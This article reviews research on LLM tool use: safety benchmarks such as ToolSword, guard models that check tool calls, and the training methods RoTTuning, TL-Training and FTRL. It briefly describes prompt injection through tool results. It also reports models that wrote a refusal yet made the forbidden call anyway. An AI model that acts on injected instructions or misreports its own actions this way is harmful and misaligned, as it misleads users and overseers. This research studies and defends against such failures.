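These brief joint proposals appear to be the closest thing to a published statement of Ye's views on AI safety. Ye has also co-written more general alignment papers. *SafeAligner* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses one model trained to be safe and another trained to be harmful to steer a third towards safer wording. Two others, from 2024 and 2026, are about improving reward models, which score a model's outputs during reinforcement learning from human feedback.

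Later research partly supports the proposal for the input stage. Nawal and colleagues trained models to refuse harmful requests in plain text, without tools. In three combinations of model and training recipe, the model then made fewer harmful tool calls and still used tools for harmless requests. Some harmful calls remained, so text training seems to help but not to be enough on its own.

The most developed defence among the studies that cite ToolSword adds a second model. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) cited ToolSword on how hard it is to detect unsafe calls in a record of a model's actions. They trained a guard model to check each call before it runs. If the guard flags a call, it outputs the reason, and the first model can then try something else. Ye and colleagues had suggested a similar use of several models at the output stage, but the guard acts earlier, before a call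 can do damage.

The guard reduced harmful tool calls by 65% on average. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 62.50% to 94.32%, and Qwen2.5 14B's rose from 42.04% to 95.45%. The guard also protected against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or other tool result. ToolSword's output tests don't cover these attacks, because their tools return bad information but no commands. In one test of prompt injection, the attack success rate against GPT-4o fell from 56.16% to 1.16%.

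Most guard models still have difficulty recognising a dangerous tool from its description, as the models in ToolSword did. On the data Mou and colleagues used to test this, two widely used guards, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, caught only 15.45% and 7.57% of unsafe calls. Their own guard caught 93.85%, but it had the advantage of being trained on other parts of the same benchmark.

### How newer models respond to harmful requests

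Newer models still make many of the calls they should refuse. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models in February 2026 on requests for restricted data or actions in fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals. With neutral instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden call in 80% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 31%. The other four ranged from 21% to 33%. With an added instruction to check that each action was authorised and appropriate, Claude's rate rose to 95% and GPT-5.2's to 73%.

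GPT-5.2's failure rate of 69% is close to GPT-4's 63.64% in ToolSword, but models may still have improved in the two years between the tests, because most requests in the newer test were disguised and, in most fields, any call to a tool holding sensitive data counted as a failure. The scoring also relied on software that Cartagena had developed, though the software uses fixed rules and wrongly flagged only 3.8% of legitimate requests.

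Sometimes a model wrote a refusal but made the forbidden call anyway, so a user who read only the reply would have thought it had declined. Even with the added safety instruction, this happened 219 times, in about 5% of runs.

Cartagena and Teixeira argue that Claude's lead came mainly from avoiding tools. In runs with at least one tool call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. This comparison puts Claude at a disadvantage because it excludes runs without tool calls, and making no call is often the correct response to a harmful request.

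A test is more informative if it checks whether a model that holds back on harmful requests still uses tools for harmless ones. Nawal and colleagues did this with GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The three models fetched a web page for 93% to 99% of requests to summarise it, but for only 21% to 44% of requests to use the same page for something harmful, so they clearly distinguished between the two. Companies have since released newer models.

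## Experiments in training models to use tools

Ye and colleagues have also tried to use training to fix the failures they found in their tests. RoTTuning (January 2024) gives a model practice with badly named tools, TL-Training (December 2024) reduces the harm from faulty training examples, and FTRL (August 2025) lets models learn by trial and error in artificial environments. All three improved tool use, although much of the evidence comes from tests that Ye and co-authors built.

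### RoTTuning and practice with badly named tools

Ye and colleagues designed RoTTuning as a remedy for the trouble with noisy names that RoTBench had revealed. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes new requests modelled on the benchmark's 105. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 4,077 were left.
2. GPT-4 answers these requests using tools. Each turn becomes one training example, for a total of 12,247.
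3. The researchers add RoTBench's kinds of noise to copies of these examples, which brings the total to 22,747.
4. They fine-tune Llama 2 7B on all of them with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones alone.

The resulting model, RoTLLaMA, chose the right tool for 76.19% of requests at the Clean level and 63.81% at the Union level, a drop of about 12 points. GPT-4 did slightly better at the Clean level but dropped by about 22 points at the Union level.

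The paper reports an average gain of 16.10 points, but this is relative to a model trained with neither the noisy examples nor LoRA. The appendix has a better comparison, which keeps LoRA and removes only the noisy examples. Averaged over the five noise levels, the noisy examples raised tool selection by about 11 points and fully correct calls by about 8. They also nearly doubled the training data, but the extra data probably wasn't the main cause of the gains, because these were almost entirely on noisy tools. Tool selection rose from 40.00% to 63.81% at the Union level, but by only two points at the Clean level, where fully correct calls fell by three points.

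RoTBench favours RoTLLaMA, which was trained on requests that imitate the benchmark's and on the same kinds of noise. RoTLLaMA was also tested on ToolSword. When tool names were swapped, it chose wrongly in 67.27% of cases, the lowest rate of the 11 models and below the average of 94.54%. When tool descriptions contained warnings, it used the risky tool in 60.00% of cases, against an average of 81.82%. Two versions of ToolLLaMA, which also started from Llama 2 7B and had over 120,000 training examples each, failed every case in both tests.

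The result on warnings is the better evidence that the training generalized, because RoTLLaMA was trained on swapped names but not on warnings. However, ToolSword comes from the same group and draws on the same tool library. An error rate of 60% is also still far too high for practical use.

### TL-Training and the faults in the training data

Ye and colleagues checked RoTLLaMA's 12,247 training examples from GPT-4 and found errors in 17%. They also looked at cases where two other tool-using models, ToolLLaMA and NexusRaven, chose the wrong tool. The wrong tool's name began the same way as the right one's in 47% of ToolLLaMA's errors and 35% of NexusRaven's. Models write text in small units called tokens, and correcting the first wrong token was enough for the model to finish the right name.

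Ye and colleagues published TL-Training in the Findings of EMNLP 2025, a companion volume to a major language-technology conference. The method has three parts. In the first, the model is not trained to imitate tool calls that returned an error message, though these calls stay in the training examples as context.

The second part gives more weight to key tokens, which are the first token of a tool's name and any later ones needed to tell it apart from tools whose names begin the same way. Their weight is

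$$w = \min\left(\max\left(\frac{|NK|}{|K|},\ 1\right),\ 9\right)$$

where $|K|$ is the number of key tokens and $|NK|$ is the number of other tokens. The other tokens have a weight of 1, so key tokens count for up to nine times as much.

The third part is reinforcement learning, with a reward that depends on the type of error:

- −2 for a call that software can't read, or that names a tool that doesn't exist
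- −1.5 for calling the wrong tool
- −0.8 for inventing a parameter, −0.5 for including an unnecessary one and −0.5 for leaving out a required one, added together if a call has more than one of these faults
- −0.25 for filling in a wrong value
- 1 for a correct call

In one of the paper's examples, a call to a weather tool named forecast gives the city as London and the number of days as 7 but omits a required parameter, aqi. The tool returns an error message naming the missing parameter. If this call appeared in the fine-tuning data, training would skip it because of the error message. If the next call is correct and four of its 24 tokens are key, each key token gets a weight of 20/4 = 5. In the reinforcement stage, the faulty call would receive a reward of −0.5 and the corrected one 1. If the faulty call had also included an invented parameter, its reward would be −1.3. A call to the right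 tool with all three parameter faults would receive −1.8, which is oddly worse than the reward for calling the wrong tool.

Ye and colleagues used this method to train CodeLLaMA-2-7B, a version of Llama 2 specialised in code, on 1,217 examples. They wrote requests that involved tools from ToolEyes, and GPT-4o supplied the solutions. The table gives the percentage of fully correct calls for the first three tests and the percentage of requests that received a valid answer for ToolEyes.

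| Test | Trained model | GPT-4-turbo | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 7B | ToolLLaMA-2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolAlpaca | 57.89 | 42.11 | 42.11 | 44.74 | 37.72 |
| BFCL-v3 | 88.33 | 76.25 | 74.58 | 87.92 | 56.67 |
| RoTBench (Clean) | 42.86 | 53.33 | 50.48 | 15.24 | 25.71 |
| ToolEyes | 77.75 | 90.31 | 87.43 | 74.08 | 52.36 |

The trained model did best on ToolAlpaca and BFCL-v3, the two tests that other groups built, so its ability was not limited to the team's own tests. However, its lead over Qwen2.5 on BFCL-v3 was only about one case. It scored below both GPT-4 models on RoTBench and ToolEyes, even though it had been trained with ToolEyes tools and RoTBench draws on the same collection.

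TL-Training is better than RoTTuning at showing which part of the method did what, because the researchers also tested each part separately:

| Training | ToolAlpaca | RoTBench (Clean) | ToolEyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.98 | 38.10 | 59.32 |
| With faulty calls skipped | 43.68 | 40.95 | 68.85 |
| With key-token weights | 43.86 | 48.57 | 63.61 |
| With rewards | 57.02 | 44.76 | 57.33 |
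| With all three | 57.89 | 42.86 | 77.75 |

The reinforcement stage accounted for almost all of the gain on ToolAlpaca, and skipping faulty calls helped more than any other single change on ToolEyes. But on RoTBench, the full method got six fewer calls right than key-token weights alone, although with 105 cases this could be chance. The reinforcement stage also adds three passes through the data, and Ye and colleagues didn't try other reward values, so some of its benefit may come from extra training.

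The trained model also matched or beat RoTLLaMA at every noise level in RoTBench without having trained on noisy tools. The two models started from different versions of Llama 2, so this result alone doesn't show that RoTTuning's noisy examples are unnecessary. Starting from a code model may itself help. In RoTBench, the two NexusRaven models, which also derive from CodeLLaMA, called nonexistent tools 6 times in total, compared with 23 times for GPT-4.

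### Fine-tuning and the loss of factual knowledge

Training a model for one task can make it worse at others. Ye and colleagues gave the TL-Training model general tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, and found that it kept its original ability and improved slightly in mathematics and coding. They attributed this partly to the small training set, but didn't test that explanation by training on a larger one.

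The study of factual knowledge that Ye wrote with Lenovo researchers gives some support to this explanation. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama models on factual questions, sorting the training facts by how often each model already got them right. Accuracy peaked at 240 examples.

The fall of up to 14% at 1,920 examples appears to combine the effects of more training data and less familiar facts. The largest reported drop, 13.69 points, is between Llama 3 8B trained on 240 facts it had got right between a quarter and half of the time and the same model trained on 1,920 facts it had never got right. The extra data lowered accuracy most when the facts were unfamiliar. With facts the model had never got right, accuracy was 8.86 points lower after training on 1,920 examples than on 240. With facts it partly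 knew, accuracy barely changed in one set of results (59.32% with 240 examples and 58.80% with 1,920).

The researchers then restored the original values of the 20% of parameters that had changed most in the Llama 3 8B model trained on 1,920 unfamiliar facts. This reversed over 90% of the total change, yet accuracy rose from 44.96% to 54.81%. Restoring 60% of the parameters destroyed the model's ability to answer. Most of the change during fine-tuning was evidently unnecessary for answering factual questions, and some of it was harmful.

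None of this involved tools, so 240 examples isn't a recommended size for tool training. A model trained to write tool calls learns a skill and a format, and may need more examples than one learning to answer short factual questions.

### FTRL and automatically built practice environments

RoTTuning and TL-Training both rely on a stronger model to demonstrate how to use the tools. In FTRL, the model tries out the tools itself and learns from a score. This requires tools that work reliably and answers that code can check. Ye and colleagues adapted the approach they had used to build ToolHop, with five steps:

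1. **Scenario decomposition:** people write questions that break down into smaller ones. A question may have one part, several independent parts, a chain in which each part depends on the last, or a mixture.
2. **Document generation:** GPT-4o drafts a document for a tool that could answer each part.
3. **Function integration:** tools that do much the same thing are merged.
4. **Complexity scaling:** the tools get broader functions, more parameters and more complicated types of data, and the set gains some tools that the question doesn't need.
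5. **Localized deployment:** each document becomes a Python function that runs on the researchers' own computers and returns the known answer when called correctly.

This produced 2,215 training questions and 200 test questions. At each turn, the model either calls tools or answers. If it makes $p$ calls and these solve $q$ parts of the question, the reward is

$$R = \frac{2q}{p+1}$$

If the model makes four calls and three of them each solve a part, the reward is 6/5 = 1.2. Without the wasted call, it would be 6/4 = 1.5. With only two calls, both successful, it would be 4/3, or about 1.33. The formula rewards solving more parts but penalises unnecessary calls.

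If the model makes no calls, a correct final answer scores $1/(t+1)$, where $t$ is the number of parts still unsolved. A correct answer therefore scores 1 if every part has been solved, while a correct guess with two parts unsolved scores a third. A wrong answer scores 0.5 if every part has been solved and 0 otherwise. An empty response scores −0.5 and a badly formatted one −0.3.

To check this design, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B with three other rewards. Rewarding only the share of calls that succeeded led the model to leave tasks unfinished, while rewarding only the number of parts solved led it to call tools too often. Multiplying the two measures made training unstable.

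They trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The table gives results for one of these, GRPO, with the models' extended reasoning mode turned off. The overall score is an average of eight measures from four tests, including τ-bench, in which a model handles simulated customer requests about retail orders and flights.

| Model | Overall before | Overall after | τ-bench before | τ-bench after |
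|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.52 | 37.80 | 5.91 | 6.91 |
| Qwen3 8B | 31.01 | 45.43 | 10.13 | 23.35 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 34.33 | 41.23 | 16.74 | 25.43 |
| Qwen3 14B | 33.34 | 44.90 | 13.74 | 24.26 |

Within each model family, the smaller model gained more overall. In reasoning mode, the two Qwen3 models gained only about 6 points. The trained models kept their scores on six tests of general knowledge, reasoning and coding.

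Two of the trained models in the table had higher overall scores than GPT-4o (42.79) and Claude Sonnet 4 (42.71), but seven of the eight measures come from tests that Ye and co-authors built. On τ-bench, the only outside test, GPT-4o scored 37.43 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 50.22, both well ahead of every trained model. All twelve combinations of model, mode and algorithm still improved on τ-bench, by about 10 points on average, so the training carried over to an unfamiliar kind of task.

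The comparison doesn't show that FTRL's environments are better than others, because no model received the same training in other environments. Ye and colleagues suggest that the gains come mainly from changes in the models' first few layers, where the parameters changed most. The size of those changes is weak evidence, since in their own study of factual knowledge, undoing the largest changes often improved the model. Restoring those layers in the FTRL models to their values before training would test the explanation more directly.

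### A similar method based on coding problems

FTRL appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026 in July, according to its publication record. *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to build practice environments, by turning pieces of the solutions to coding problems into tools that a model can call. As in FTRL, code can check the results.

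Training in CodeGym raised Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy on τ-bench by 8.7 points. FTRL raised Qwen2.5 14B's score by 8.69 points with GRPO and 10.09 with the other algorithm. The two can't be strictly ranked because the models differ in size, but the similar gains suggest that practice with checkable tasks matters more than how those tasks are built. Ye did not work on CodeGym, but three of its authors also worked on FTRL, so it is not fully independent evidence.

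### The missing safety tests

Neither TL-Training nor FTRL tests whether the trained models refuse harmful requests. The only direct evidence on safety for any of the three methods comes from ToolSword, where RoTLLaMA, the model trained with RoTTuning, complied with all 55 plain harmful requests. This doesn't show that RoTTuning made the model less safe, because RoTLLaMA started from the base version of Llama 2, which had no safety training.

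FTRL would be a better place to look for such a loss, because its Qwen models had already been tuned to follow instructions, and such models usually learn to refuse some requests. While parts of a question remain unsolved, FTRL's reward gives a refusal 0 and any useful call more than 0. This is appropriate for the harmless practice questions, but the models could learn to call tools for harmful requests too. Researchers could test for this by running the same harmful requests before and after training. They could also add harmful requests to the practice questions and reward refusals.
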